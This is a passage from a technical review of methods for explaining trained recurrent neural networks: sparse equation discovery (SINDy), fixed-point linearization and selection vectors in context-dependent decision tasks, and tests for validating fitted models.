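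The eigenvalues explain why the recovered balanced model went wrong. For the difference, the eigenvalue is about +0.04 instead of the true value of 0, and for the sum it is about −1.78 instead of −20. The first error turns a perfect integrator into an unstable one, in which the difference grows by a factor of $e$ every 25 time units. This fits the recovered model's decisions, which came much too early. The second error probably comes from the smoothing that SINDy needs for noisy data. In the true model, the sum decays by a factor of $e$ in 0.05 time units, or five time steps, so smoothing would remove much of that motion.

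Lenfesty and colleagues also compared the choice accuracy and decision times of the original and recovered models, giving both the same random noise. Fits to single trials had mixed results. For the drift-diffusion, balanced and bistable models, the recovered model's accuracy diverged from the original's as the signal grew stronger, partly because faster decisions left less data to fit. The drift-diffusion model's accuracy moved back toward the original's at the strongest signals, and fitting all trials together greatly improved this model. The unstable accumulators were recovered well with either method that used many trials, while the recovered bistable model still matched the original's accuracy poorly at strong signals.

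For the balanced accumulators, an equation with only constant terms matched the choices best, although the true equation is linear. Decay and inhibition cancel in the difference between the accumulators, so an equation without either can produce similar decisions. A good match in behaviour therefore does not show that a network lacks these terms, or what would happen if one of them changed.

The team avoided another error that would have hidden a perfect integrator. A simulated trial stops when it reaches a decision threshold, so an average at late times includes only the trials that have not yet reached one. The averaged curve levels off below the threshold, and fitting SINDy to it would produce a stable fixed point that the model doesn't have.

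Exact velocities remove the noise problem for a trained RNN, but whether SINDy keeps a slow leak still depends on the coordinates. Suppose $k = 10.02$ and $b = 10$, so that the difference leaks at a rate of 0.02. In the variables $y_1$ and $y_2$, all the coefficients of the state are about 10 in size, so a threshold of 0.05 deletes none of them and the fitted model keeps the leak. In the variables $y_1 - y_2$ and $y_1 + y_2$, the leak is a separate coefficient of −0.02, which the same threshold deletes. Principal components are likely to resemble the second pair, because the stored total varies along the difference. SINDy is therefore most likely to delete an integrator's leak in the coordinates that make the integrator easiest to read.

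## Context-dependent decisions: what selects the relevant input

In context-dependent integration, a cue determines which of two streams of evidence the network should add up. Mante and colleagues used two vectors computed from a trained network's Jacobian to explain how it does this. Marraffa and colleagues later used a polynomial in one variable to describe a network trained on the same task, and they present this account as an alternative. The polynomial is related to a sparse equation but is not one. None of the studies below applies SINDy to a network trained on this task, so this section's results about sparse equations come from worked examples.

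### Irrelevant evidence reaches the decision circuit

Mante and colleagues analysed 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals, which combine the activity of several neurons. They recorded these in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex that helps select and execute eye movements. They reduced the average responses to 12 principal components, then used regression to find four perpendicular axes within them, one each for choice, motion, colour and context.

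The recordings make it unlikely that irrelevant evidence is filtered out before it reaches the circuit that makes the decision. In one monkey, strong motion evidence moved the activity further along the motion axis when it was irrelevant than medium motion evidence did when it was relevant. Yet the strong evidence had almost no effect on the choice, while the medium evidence had a large one. The axes also kept nearly the same directions in both contexts, which counts against the idea that context turns the relevant input towards the choice axis, or the choice axis towards the relevant input. The second monkey's motion signals fit this pattern, but its colour signals resembled its choice signals too closely to rule out early filtering.

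The team then trained a network on the task, comparing its output with the correct answer, +1 or −1, only at the end of the stimulus. The trained network reproduced the main features of the recordings, except that its motion and colour signals lasted as long as the input, whereas in the monkeys they faded before the dots disappeared.

### Two lines and a selection vector

Mante and colleagues found a row of fixed points in each context when the sensory inputs were off. Each row runs along the choice axis between two attractors, one for each choice. The two rows lie in different parts of state space because the context input stays on and shifts the activity. At each fixed point between the attractors, one eigenvalue is close to zero and the others have strongly negative real parts. The right eigenvector $r$ of the near-zero eigenvalue points towards the neighbouring fixed points, so each row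 is an approximate line attractor.

The matching left eigenvector $l$ is the selection vector. If $l\cdot r = 1$ and a brief input displaces the state by $b$, every other mode decays and the state comes to rest at a displacement of

$$(l\cdot b)\,r .$$

The network therefore integrates an input in proportion to $l\cdot b$. It does not integrate an input whose $b$ is perpendicular to $l$, even if that input first pushes the state far along the line.

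A worked example in two variables shows how this can happen. Let $\delta_1$ be the position along the line and $\delta_2$ the distance from it, with motion evidence $s_m$ and colour evidence $s_c$:

$$\dot\delta_1 = k\,\delta_2 + s_m + s_c, \qquad \dot\delta_2 = -\delta_2 + s_m - s_c .$$

A motion pulse displaces the state by $(1,1)$ and a colour pulse by $(1,-1)$, in both contexts. Context changes only $k$, which is 1 when motion is relevant and −1 when colour is. The line points along $(1,0)$ in both contexts, but the selection vector is $(1,k)$.

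| | Motion pulse | Colour pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate movement along the line, either context | 1 | 1 |
| Final movement when motion is relevant | 2 | 0 |
| Final movement when colour is relevant | 0 | 2 |

As $\delta_2$ decays after the pulse, it moves the state along the line. This doubles the initial movement if the pulse is relevant and cancels it if the pulse is irrelevant. A sustained irrelevant input of strength $s$ shifts the state along the line by $s$ and no further, and the shift disappears once the input stops.

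The trained network behaves the same way. The team placed it at each fixed point, gave it a one-millisecond motion or colour pulse, and followed it back to the line. Motion pulses had similar projections onto the line in both contexts, but produced a large lasting movement only when motion was relevant. The linear system approximated these responses well. All along both lines, the selection vector was nearly perpendicular to the irrelevant input and had a large projection onto the relevant one.

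Context can change the selection vector because it moves the state to a region where the tanh curves have different slopes, and the Jacobian depends on those slopes.

The mechanism doesn't depend on having a good line attractor. Mante and colleagues trained one variant without internal noise and only on strong evidence, so it didn't need to integrate for long. It developed a saddle between two attractors instead of a line. Another variant had a built-in tendency to move towards one of the choices. In each context, its only fixed point was the attractor for that choice, which the state approached along a curve of slow points. In both variants, the selection vector at the slow points determined which input moved the state towards a choice, which is useful evidence for the mechanism where the line attractor is disputed.

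But the pulse test starts at fixed points and uses brief inputs. The nearest-point rule makes large errors on this task, which suggests that a method that describes pulses near the line well may not do so for a whole trial.

### A choice between two basins

Marraffa and colleagues removed the noise, held all the inputs constant and examined where the state ends up. Their 100-unit network may not have the 2013 weights, because they attribute it both to Mante's team and to Krause, Cook and colleagues, who trained networks on tasks from earlier neuroscience studies for *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* (2022). The training targets also seem to differ. In the later description, the target output covers the whole trial and is constant before the evidence begins. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from comparing two different networks.

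With the sensory inputs off, they found a stable fixed point near the origin, where trials begin, and two more attractors, one for each choice. The eigenvalue of the slowest mode at the central point is well separated from the rest, so nearby states move quickly onto a curve, the slowest spectral submanifold of that point, and then slowly along it. On this account, the "line attractor" is this curve, and the states on it look stationary only because they move slowly toward the fixed point.

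With relevant evidence of 0.15, the central attractor is gone. Two attractors remain, with an unstable point between them that has a single growing direction. The curve leaving the unstable point leads to both choices, and the motion on it follows

$$\dot\eta = a_1\eta + a_2\eta^2 + a_3\eta^3 + a_4\eta^4 + a_5\eta^5 .$$

Simulated trajectories lie an average of about 0.007 from the fitted curve, and the predicted trajectories have a normalized error of about 0.03. Five coefficients are few enough to read, and the plot of $\dot\eta$ against $\eta$ shows both attractors and the unstable point that separates their basins. States on opposite sides of that point end at different choices.

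The inputs affect the decision by moving that boundary. When the two streams disagreed (−0.15 and 0.15) and the team gradually weakened one context cue while strengthening the other, the number of fixed points stayed the same, but the unstable point moved along the curve. States near the origin changed their destination when the two cues were equally strong. Varying the irrelevant evidence between −0.036 and 0.036 barely changed the motion along the curve.

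Varying the relevant evidence between −0.15 and 0.15 changed the number of fixed points. Four saddle-node bifurcations occur between about −0.015 and 0.020. Two create a pair of fixed points, one stable and one unstable, and in the other two such a pair merges and vanishes. The unstable point used for positive evidence therefore doesn't exist for strongly negative evidence, so the polynomial has no single fixed point to start from across the whole range. Marraffa and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fit one parameter-dependent model to all values of the relevant input. They argue that an attracting curve persists through all four bifurcations, but at least each side of the critical range needs its own polynomial, and each value of the evidence may need its own.

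This substantially limits a method meant to replace a list of local models. A direct fit to many states and inputs, as in SINDy, would not require a persistent fixed point, but it would need a coordinate that works along the whole curve and enough terms to reproduce four bifurcations within a narrow range of inputs.

### How far the accounts conflict

The sharpest disagreement is about the direction of the input. Marraffa and colleagues projected the input vector onto the curve and found that this projection does not determine the choice. When the relevant evidence was 0.036, the projection pointed towards the wrong attractor, but the network still chose correctly. They conclude that the outcome is determined by where the starting state lies relative to the basin boundary.

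Their result agrees with the 2013 account, and a wrong-way projection is not evidence against a selection vector. Mante and colleagues had already reported that an input's projection onto the line doesn't predict how much the network integrates it. SSMLearn uses a perpendicular projection, while the selection vector is a left eigenvector and generally points in a different direction. In the two-variable example, a motion input of $(-0.5, 2)$ has a perpendicular projection of −0.5 but a selected component of $-0.5 + 2 = 1.5$ when motion is relevant, so the state first moves the wrong way and then ends up on the right side.

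In their reanalysis, Marraffa and colleagues also note that the curve keeps roughly the same shape and direction as the inputs and context change. But the curve's direction at a fixed point is the right eigenvector. In the example, the right eigenvector is $(1,0)$ in both contexts, while the selection vector, which is the left eigenvector, turns by 90 degrees. To test the 2013 account on their network, they would have to compute the left eigenvectors.

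Part of the difference comes from when each description begins. The team started its reduced trajectories after the fast motion towards the curve had died away. After a brief pulse, selection happens during exactly that motion. Under sustained evidence, its effect also appears in the motion along the curve, and this connects the two accounts mathematically. Let $z$ be the position along the slow curve, $F(z)$ the velocity there without evidence, and $s$ a small constant input. To first order,

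$$\dot z = F(z) + (l\cdot b)\,s .$$

At a basin boundary $z^*$ the velocity is zero and $F'(z^*)$ is positive. Differentiating with respect to $s$ gives

$$\frac{dz^*}{ds} = -\frac{l\cdot b}{F'(z^*)} .$$

Positive relevant evidence pushes the boundary towards the negative choice, which enlarges the basin of the positive choice. An irrelevant input perpendicular to the selection vector does not move the boundary. Marraffa and colleagues found both effects. The selection vector explains why the boundary moves, and the reduced polynomial gives its new position when the evidence is too strong for a first-order estimate.

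The following worked example, with coefficients chosen by hand, has one variable and a fifth-order velocity:

$$\dot z = -z\,(z^2 - 0.09)(z^2 - 1) + s .$$

Here $l\cdot b = 1$ for the relevant evidence $s$. Without evidence, the attractors are at $z = -1$, 0 and 1. The central one disappears in a saddle-node bifurcation when $|s|$ exceeds 0.0101. The trials in the table all start at $z = 0$ and use the three evidence strengths from the network's training.

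| Evidence $s$ | Attractors | Edge of the negative basin | First-order estimate of the edge | End of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, 0, 1 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.009 | −1.00, 0.12, 1.00 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.036 | −0.98, 1.02 | −0.44 | −0.52 | 1.02 |
| 0.15 | −0.85, 1.07 | −0.73 | −1.22 | 1.07 |

The first-order estimate is accurate for the weakest evidence. For the strongest evidence, it puts the boundary beyond the negative attractor, which would mean the negative choice had disappeared. The full equation still has that attractor, as does the 100-unit network.

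Early in the trial, the same equation behaves almost like a perfect integrator. With evidence of 0.15, the state reaches 0.30 after 2.1 time units, compared with 0.31 for a perfect integrator. The state then speeds up, passes 0.8 after 4.4 time units, when a perfect integrator would take 5.3, and settles at an attractor. Whether an analyst sees integration or a choice between two basins therefore depends on whether they look only at the first few time units or only at the end.

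Switching the evidence from 0.036 to −0.036 partway through a trial distinguishes the two descriptions better. A perfect integrator can always cancel the earlier evidence if the reversed evidence lasts long enough. In the example, the boundary under the reversed evidence is at 0.44, and the state crosses it after about 13 time units of the initial evidence. If the switch comes later than that, evidence of −0.036 won't change the choice, however long it lasts. Applying this test to a trained network would show when in a trial the basins begin to affect the choice.

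The bifurcations also give a rough measure of how flat the "line" is. If the gain $l\cdot b$ is about the same along the curve, a fixed point vanishes when the effect of the evidence exceeds the strongest opposing flow near it. All four bifurcations occur at evidence values within 0.020 of zero, so the flow that holds the central states in place is no stronger than the effect of evidence of size 0.020. This value is only 13% of the strongest evidence used in training, so the flow has little effect along most of the curve when evidence is strong. However, it is more than twice the size of the weakest evidence, ±0.009.

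Both weak values lie inside the range where the number of fixed points changes. If a central attractor still exists at 0.009, constant evidence without noise may leave the network undecided, as in the table. Noise could then push the network's state across the basin boundary. The reanalysis applied its noisy model only to the period before the evidence began, so it doesn't show how the network handles weak evidence under training conditions. The basins for constant input are only an approximation when the evidence fluctuates, because the boundary moves with the evidence. For the noisy task, an analyst needs to know how the network adds up the fluctuations, which the selection vector addresses directly.

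I would not call either account wrong on this evidence.

The reduced polynomial describes the network better when evidence is strong and constant late in a trial, while the selection vector is better for brief or fluctuating evidence near the slow curve.

### What a short equation can tell about selection

Suppose an analyst describes the decision with one latent variable and fits a linear equation in which the gains depend on the context $c$:

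$$\dot z = \lambda z + g_1(c)\,s_1 + g_2(c)\,s_2 .$$

If $z$ is the component that the selection vector picks out, $z = l_c\cdot\delta$, the equation follows from the linear system, and

$$g_i(c) = l_c\cdot b_i(c) .$$

In the two-variable example, let $c = 1$ when motion is relevant and $c = 0$ when colour is. The result is

$$\dot z = 2c\,s_m + 2s_c - 2c\,s_c .$$

These three terms completely describe the network's behaviour, which is to integrate the relevant stream with a gain of 2 and the irrelevant one with a gain of 0. SINDy could find these terms if its library contained products of context and evidence.

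But each gain is the dot product of two vectors, and the equation doesn't show which one context changed. A second network could keep $k$ at 1, so that the selection vector is always $(1,1)$, and have context change the inputs instead. A motion pulse displaces the state by $(1,1)$ when motion is relevant and by $(1,-1)$ when it isn't, and a colour pulse does the opposite. The gains are again 2 and 0, so this network has the same three-term equation. Its inputs also have the same length and the same projection onto the line in both contexts. After a pulse, its movement along the line matches the first network's at every moment.

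To separate the two networks, the analyst can compute the Jacobian and the input vectors in each context. A sparse equation can also do it if it keeps $\delta_2$ as a second latent variable. For the first network, the equations are

$$\dot\delta_1 = (2c-1)\,\delta_2 + s_m + s_c, \qquad \dot\delta_2 = -\delta_2 + s_m - s_c ,$$

and for the second,

$$\dot\delta_1 = \delta_2 + s_m + s_c, \qquad \dot\delta_2 = -\delta_2 + (2c-1)(s_m - s_c) .$$

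Context multiplies the activity in one network and the evidence in the other. The one-variable equation is shorter, but it omits the term that would identify the mechanism. If the encoder is allowed to depend on context, it could hide the difference again, because reversing the sign of $\delta_2$ in one context turns the first network into the second.

The choice of latent variable can also make selection disappear from the fit. Suppose the analyst uses the position along the line, $\delta_1$, as a principal component analysis might suggest, and regresses its velocity on the two streams alone. Let the streams be independent, with fluctuations that last for a typical time $\theta$, measured in units of the decay time of $\delta_2$. Because the regression can't see $\delta_2$, it attributes to the current evidence whatever part of $\delta_2$ correlates with it. That part is $\theta/(1+\theta)$,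 so the estimated gains are

$$g_{\rm relevant} = 1 + \frac{\theta}{1+\theta}, \qquad g_{\rm irrelevant} = \frac{1}{1+\theta} .$$

| Duration of the fluctuations, $\theta$ | Relevant gain | Irrelevant gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 0.09 |
| True values | 2 | 0 |

When the evidence changes rapidly, the fitted equation wrongly implies that the network hardly distinguishes between the streams. This error could occur in the 2013 task, where the noisy evidence changes at every time step. Using $l_c\cdot\delta$ as the latent variable removes the error, but the analyst then needs the linearization to set up the sparse regression.

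### Whether context changes the input or the circuit

Zhang, Feng and Min, in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, split the difference in gain between the relevant and irrelevant contexts into two parts:

$$\Delta(l\cdot b) = \Delta b\cdot\bar l + \bar b\cdot\Delta l .$$

Here $\Delta$ means the difference between contexts and a bar means the average over them. The identity is exact. The first part is input modulation and the second is selection vector modulation. For motion in the two-variable examples, input modulation is 0 and selection vector modulation is 2 in the first network, while in the second they are 2 and 0.

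They trained rank-one networks on a version of the task developed for rats, in which sounds arrive as separate pulses that differ in location and pitch. The animal has to judge one property and ignore the other. In the networks, the selection vector was the same in both contexts but the direction of the input changed, so all the selection came from input modulation. Pagan and colleagues had already proved that rank-one networks can select input only in this way.

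This appears to contradict Mante and colleagues, who defined the network's input directions by its input weights, which context can't change. Much of the contradiction comes from the choice of coordinates, as the rank-one network from the section on reduced models shows. Its recurrent matrix is $\frac1N\,m\,n^{\mathsf T}$, so in context $c$, with tanh slopes $D_c$, an input along $I$ has the gain

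$$g(c) = \frac1N\,n^{\mathsf T}D_c\,I .$$

The same network shows pure selection vector modulation if we measure each unit's activity before the tanh, and pure input modulation if we measure its firing rate after the tanh. In the first case, the selection vector is $D_c n/N$ and the input vector is $I$, so only the selection vector depends on context. In the second, they are $n/N$ and $D_c I$, so only the input vector depends on context. Zhang and colleagues use the second convention, multiplying each input weight by the slope of its unit.

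A fixed linear change of axes would leave the two parts of the identity unchanged. The tanh changes them because its slope depends on the state, which depends on the context. The claim that a trained network's selection vector changes is therefore incomplete unless the analyst says whether it refers to activities or firing rates, although the gain is the same in both.

With firing rates as the convention, a higher rank makes a real difference. Zhang and colleagues built a rank-three network by hand in which each stream takes an extra step before it reaches the decision. Input 1 drives an intermediate variable through the vector $n_1$, that variable appears in the activity along $m_1$, and $n_{\rm dv}$ passes it on to the decision variable. If the remaining overlaps are zero, the selection vector is proportional to

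$$n_{\rm dv} + w_1(c)\,n_1 + w_2(c)\,n_2, \qquad w_i(c) = \frac1N\,n_{\rm dv}^{\mathsf T}D_c\,m_i .$$

In a rank-one network, only $n_{\rm dv}$ is present, so the selection vector has no other direction to rotate towards. In the rank-three network, context changes $w_1$ and $w_2$, the strengths of the second step, while the first step stays the same. The selection vector rotated between contexts while the input directions stayed fixed.

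The extra step should also delay the response. If every stage decays at the rate of a single unit, these equations imply that a pulse produces 63% of its final effect on the decision variable after one time constant in the rank-one network, but 26% in the rank-three network. The delay identifies the extra step in this design, but an unconstrained network could combine several routes.

Standard plots of average activity cannot distinguish the designs, because evidence can vanish along the selection vector and remain in every perpendicular direction. When Zhang and colleagues applied the kind of regression axes used in 2013 to both networks, the irrelevant evidence was clearly visible in each. This result weakens the argument from the monkey recordings, where the presence of irrelevant evidence seemed to exclude a change in the inputs. It doesn't affect the analysis of the trained network,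 whose selection vector was computed from known weights.

The rank-three network shows what is possible, but training may rarely produce such a network. The unconstrained networks that Valente and colleagues reduced to rank one can evidently work almost entirely by input modulation, if activity is measured as firing rates.

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, describe the mechanism as connections in a small recurrent circuit, which they fit to the activity of trained networks. The circuit's nodes stand for task variables such as context, evidence and choice. In the fitted circuits, the context nodes inhibit the nodes for irrelevant evidence. For example, a node with the response $[1 + s - h]_+$ passes on any evidence $s$ between −1 and 1 when the inhibition $h$ is 0. When $h = 2$, its output is 0 over the same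 range, so the gain falls from 1 to 0.

The diagram is easier to read than a selection vector, and it shows which connections matter. Langdon and Engel tested this by changing the connectivity of the full networks in the patterns identified from the circuit, and the behaviour changed as predicted. They also report that monkey prefrontal cortex suppresses irrelevant evidence during the same task. Mante and colleagues had also seen the irrelevant signals weaken somewhat, but judged the effect too small to explain the behaviour. The two findings are compatible if the suppression acts mainly on the part of the signal that influences the choice.

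In the brain, it is still unclear whether context changes the recurrent dynamics or the inputs. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear systems with external inputs to the monkeys' prefrontal responses. Models in which context changed the recurrent dynamics and models in which it changed the inputs fitted equally well. The models with changing inputs needed only subtle changes, so the failure to see a large one in the recordings doesn't rule them out. Recordings from the areas that supply the evidence could help, because these models predict how much context should alter the signals before they reach prefrontal cortex.

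## What would show that an explanation is right

Researchers usually check a linearization against the network's fixed points and its response to small perturbations, and a fitted equation by the trajectories it predicts. A model can pass one of these checks and fail the other, so the choice of test can determine which method looks better.

### Predicted states

One-step error is the distance between the next state a model predicts and the state the network actually reaches. This test favors sparse regression, which chooses its coefficients to minimize nearly the same quantity. Linearization has no coefficients to adjust, and Smith and colleagues reported one-step errors of 29% and 39% for it under the nearest-point rule.

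A small one-step error is weak evidence for a model if the state barely moves in each step. For the integrator with a leak of 0.02, no input and steps of 0.1, a model without the leak predicts no change, yet its error is only 0.2% of the stored value per step. Over 100 steps, these errors add up to the 18% loss calculated earlier. Dividing the one-step error by the distance the state moves, instead of by the size of the state, reveals the mistake because it gives an error of 100%.

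Comparing long simulated trajectories with the data favors a single equation over a list of linear systems, because the list needs a switching rule and its errors build up. But a good model can also do badly on this test. A slight error in frequency eventually puts an oscillator out of phase, and in a chaotic system even a perfect model diverges from the data if its starting state is slightly off. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, by Göring and colleagues, rejects mean squared error for this reason, and because that error may not reveal that a model lacks an attractor.

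Göring's team proposes two other measures. The statistical error compares how much time the true system and the model spend in each part of state space. It is the average distance between these two distributions when they are projected onto random directions. The topological error is the share of starting states for which the model gets the long-term behaviour wrong. The model is right for a starting state if it ends up close to the true attractor and its Lyapunov exponents have the correct signs, with the largest within 25% of the true value. Lyapunov exponents are the average rates at which small displacements grow or shrink along a trajectory. At a fixed point they are the real parts of the eigenvalues.

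Their main test case, the Duffing system, shows how the statistical error works. It describes a damped oscillator with two resting positions:

$$\dot x = y, \qquad \dot y = -\tfrac12 y + x - \tfrac1{10}x^3 .$$

The attractors are at $x = \pm3.16$, with a saddle at the origin. If a model has only the right attractor, a trajectory that starts in the left basin ends 6.32 away from the true state. The average projection of that distance onto a random direction in the plane is $6.32 \times 2/\pi$, or about 4.0. The error can be zero for starts in the right basin, so the total error grows in proportion to the size of the basin that the model misses. Göring and colleagues prove this proportionality for both of their errors.

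Neither measure is enough for the networks discussed here. A model that runs twice as fast as the network everywhere still spends the same share of its time in each place, so over long runs its statistical error is zero. The topological error usually detects the wrong speed through the largest Lyapunov exponent. But that exponent is zero for a limit cycle or a perfect line attractor, so a relative error of 25% has no meaning there. For an integrator, the analyst has to compare the time constants and the drift directly.

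### Fixed points, time constants and basins

Checking for the network's own fixed points and eigenvalues tests only the discovered equation, since linearization computes them from the weights. An equation can fit the activity closely and still fail this test. *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making*, a Princeton thesis, compares networks trained to judge streams of randomly timed clicks with models fitted to their activity. The fitted models could match the data without preserving the networks' characteristic time constants. They were neural differential equations (neural ODEs), in which a neural network gives the rate of change, so the result doesn't directly concern SINDy. The cubic fit to a single tanh unit also got the rates wrong, however. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) provides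 simulated datasets and quality metrics for wider comparisons of models of neural activity.

A global equation can describe basin boundaries better than a list of fixed points, which gives only a flat approximation to the boundary near each saddle. The test is to start the network and the model from the same states and count how often they end at different attractors. The score depends largely on the starting states. In a network of 100 units, a random push of length 1 typically has a component of only about 0.1 along the direction that crosses the boundary, so most random pushes don't change the final attractor and almost any model looks accurate. Pushes along the left eigenvector of the saddle's growing direction are a harder test. The analyst can lengthen them until the network ends at a different attractor, then compare that length with the model's prediction.

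### From one basin to the next

Göring and colleagues also asked whether a model fitted in one basin can predict what happens in another. They prove that a SINDy model can if the library contains the true terms and no combination of library functions is zero along the whole training trajectory.

The reasoning is short. Suppose two equations with coefficients $\theta_i$ and $\theta_i'$ both match the velocity along a trajectory $x(t)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

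$$\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i')\,\psi_i(x(t)) = 0 ,$$

where the $\psi_i$ are the library functions. If no combination of them vanishes along the trajectory, all the coefficients must be equal. One trajectory then fixes the equation everywhere, including in basins it never enters.

A trajectory on the circle $x^2+y^2=1$ breaks the second condition. The polynomial $x^2+y^2-1$ is zero on the circle, and so are its products with $x$ and with $y$, which are third order. Adding any of these to the equation leaves the fit unchanged but alters the motion off the circle. The analyst can detect this problem by summing the matrices $\psi(x_k)\psi(x_k)^{\mathsf T}$ over the data points. If the sum has an eigenvalue of zero, the data cannot determine the equation.

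The experimental results are consistent with the theorem. With a third-order library and data from one basin, SINDy found both attractors of the Duffing system. With a second-order library, it found both chaotic attractors of a system similar to Lorenz's. For a third system with two cycles, it recovered the correct equation from data on the inner cycle but not from data on the outer one, whose points satisfy a polynomial equation.

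A library without the Duffing system's cubic term gave a model that was correct only locally. For example, if the samples lie very close to the right-hand attractor and the library stops at second order, the position-dependent part of the fitted $\dot y$ is about $-2\delta - 0.95\delta^2$, where $\delta = x - 3.16$. This model has its saddle at $x = 1.05$ instead of 0 and has no attractor on the left. With only linear terms, the fit is the linearization at the right-hand attractor, which has neither the saddle nor the left-hand attractor.

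More flexible models have no such guarantee. If a model can represent any smooth vector field, infinitely many versions match the training basin perfectly and are wrong elsewhere. Göring's group fitted piecewise-linear RNNs, neural ODEs and reservoir computers (random recurrent networks with trained output weights) to four Duffing trajectories from one basin. Each type of model failed to generalize to the unseen attractor in 50 independent trainings, and for the RNNs, more data from the same basin did not help. All three could learn both attractors from data covering both basins. But when the group took RNNs that already had both attractors and retrained them on one basin, the error in the other rose about 20-fold.

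Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, obtained the opposite result with a reservoir computer on the same Duffing system. They trained it on ten trajectories from one basin, and it correctly predicted the location of a second fixed-point attractor. Their reservoir received ten observations of each new trajectory before predicting the rest, whereas Göring's received one. The amount of training data also differed, so it is unclear what caused the different results. The theorem shows that wrong models exist, not that training must find one, so this result doesn't contradict it. But it does suggest that failure isn't inevitable for models without a library.

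Most of this problem disappears for a trained RNN, because the analyst can sample the velocity in any basin and away from any special trajectory. The condition on the library still applies, and for the latent variables of a large network it is harder to meet than the condition on sampling. The analyst also cannot sample everywhere in practice. For a network of 100 units, a grid with only two values per unit has $2^{100}$ states, about $10^{30}$, so the analyst can still miss an attractor that no sample comes near.

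One useful test is to hold out a basin of attraction when fitting the equation. For a three-bit flip-flop, the analyst could fit the equation to states around seven of the eight memories and check whether it predicts the dynamics around the eighth. If it does, it has probably captured a rule that holds across all eight basins. If it fails there but fits all eight when given all the data, it is only a compact summary of the samples.

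Inputs outside the training range also test extrapolation, which polynomials do poorly because their highest-power term dominates there. With a constant input of 5, the single tanh unit comes to rest at 7.00. The linear system at the unit's positive attractor predicts 7.91, and the cubic equation predicts 3.69. Repeating the fixed-point search with the new input gives the exact answer, as does an equation with the correct tanh term.

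### Formulas taken from another model

Some researchers first fit a neural network to data, then look for a formula that describes the fitted network. Ioannou, Liò and Cicuta (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems*, tested this with a simulated model of bacteria adapting to new nutrients. The model has three equations. They trained a neural ODE on ten points per hour from the first two hours of each simulation, then ran symbolic regression on its output. Symbolic regression recovered two of the equations. The third was

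$$\dot\psi = 2.079 - 3.78\,\phi - \lambda - \lambda\psi ,$$

where $\psi$ and $\phi$ are state variables and $\lambda$ is a combination of them that the researchers supplied as an input. From the neural ODE, symbolic regression obtained

$$\dot\psi \approx 2.024 - 3.54\,\phi - \lambda - \psi .$$

The last term is wrong, but the formula's mean squared error against the neural ODE's output was only 0.000019, so a check against that intermediate model would not reveal the mistake. When the same method was given clean data from the true equations, it recovered all three, so the error came from the neural ODE.

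With 5% noise in the data, the result was the opposite. Symbolic regression recovered two equations from a neural ODE trained on the noisy data but only one from the data directly, apparently because the neural ODE smoothed the noise. Three equations and a single nutrient shift are little evidence, but they suggest that an intermediate model may help when an RNN has to be studied from noisy recordings. Anyone with the network's weights already has exact velocities and should fit the equation to those.

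Putting the formula back into the original network avoids testing it only against an approximation. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) replaced three of a language model's feedforward layers with formulas that took 32 principal components as inputs and gave 8 as outputs. The model's perplexity, which is higher when it predicts text worse, rose by 3.14 from a baseline of 10.62. Reducing the dimensions without formulas raised it by 3.11, so the formulas added only 0.03. Removing the three layers altogether raised it by 6.97.

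The same comparison would work for an RNN. In the first run, the analyst would replace the network's update with the latent equation, convert the latent variables back into unit activities and measure performance on the task. The second run would keep the true update but force the state onto the latent surface at every step. If both runs fail, the problem is in the coordinates, and if only the first fails, it is in the equation.

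### Comparing whole flows

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) compares two networks' motion without giving an equation for either. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, designed it partly because linearizing around fixed points gives no description of the global dynamics. They stack each state with its recent past, which makes the motion closer to linear, and fit one matrix that predicts the next step. They then rotate or reflect one network's matrix to match the other's as closely as possible:

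$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C^{\mathsf T}C = I}\,\bigl\|A_x - C A_y C^{-1}\bigr\|_F .$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The team trained 240 flip-flop networks with different architectures and found that the distances between them were close to zero. DSA separated a line attractor, a pair of attractors and a single attractor even when their average trajectories were indistinguishable.

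A large distance does not prove that two networks compute differently. The matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0.9&1\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

describe the same linear system in different coordinates, but the best rotation leaves a distance of 0.85. Ostrow and colleagues note that an analyst who only wants to test for equivalence can allow any invertible $C$, which removes this difference. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, object that a valid match must also come from a relabelling of the states, and prove that systems without such a relabelling can still match perfectly. Their alternative searches over relabellings, but they tested it only on one-dimensional systems and included the correct relabelling in the search.

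*InputDSA* points out that DSA may classify two similar systems as different if they receive different inputs. This may explain a result in *Identifying task-specific dynamics in recurrent neural networks using Dynamical Similarity Analysis* (Ghalambor, 2024), which covered five architectures and six tasks. For most pairs of tasks, DSA could already separate the networks before training, when they differed only in their inputs. DSA can therefore help check whether a fitted equation has similar dynamics to the network when both receive the same inputs, but it can't identify which fixed point or term is wrong.

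### A joint procedure

An analyst can check fixed-point linearization and sparse regression against each other by applying both to the same network. The fixed-point search should come first, because the analyst can use the network's weights to check each point it finds independently. The analyst holds the input constant and starts the search from states the network visited and from states displaced from them. For each point found, the analyst records the eigenvalues of the linearized dynamics and how fast the state still moves there.

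The analyst next fits the equation to samples that should include states on both sides of every known saddle, states pushed off the usual trajectories, and a region reserved for testing. The analyst then solves the fitted equation for its zeros, converts each one back to a full hidden state, and starts a new fixed-point search in the network from that state. Where the fixed points match, the equation's eigenvalues should equal those of the network's Jacobian in the directions that the latent variables cover. The analyst should not compare individual coefficients or matrix entries, because these depend on the coordinates. Finally, the analyst runs the equation and the network from the same starting states to check whether their basins agree.

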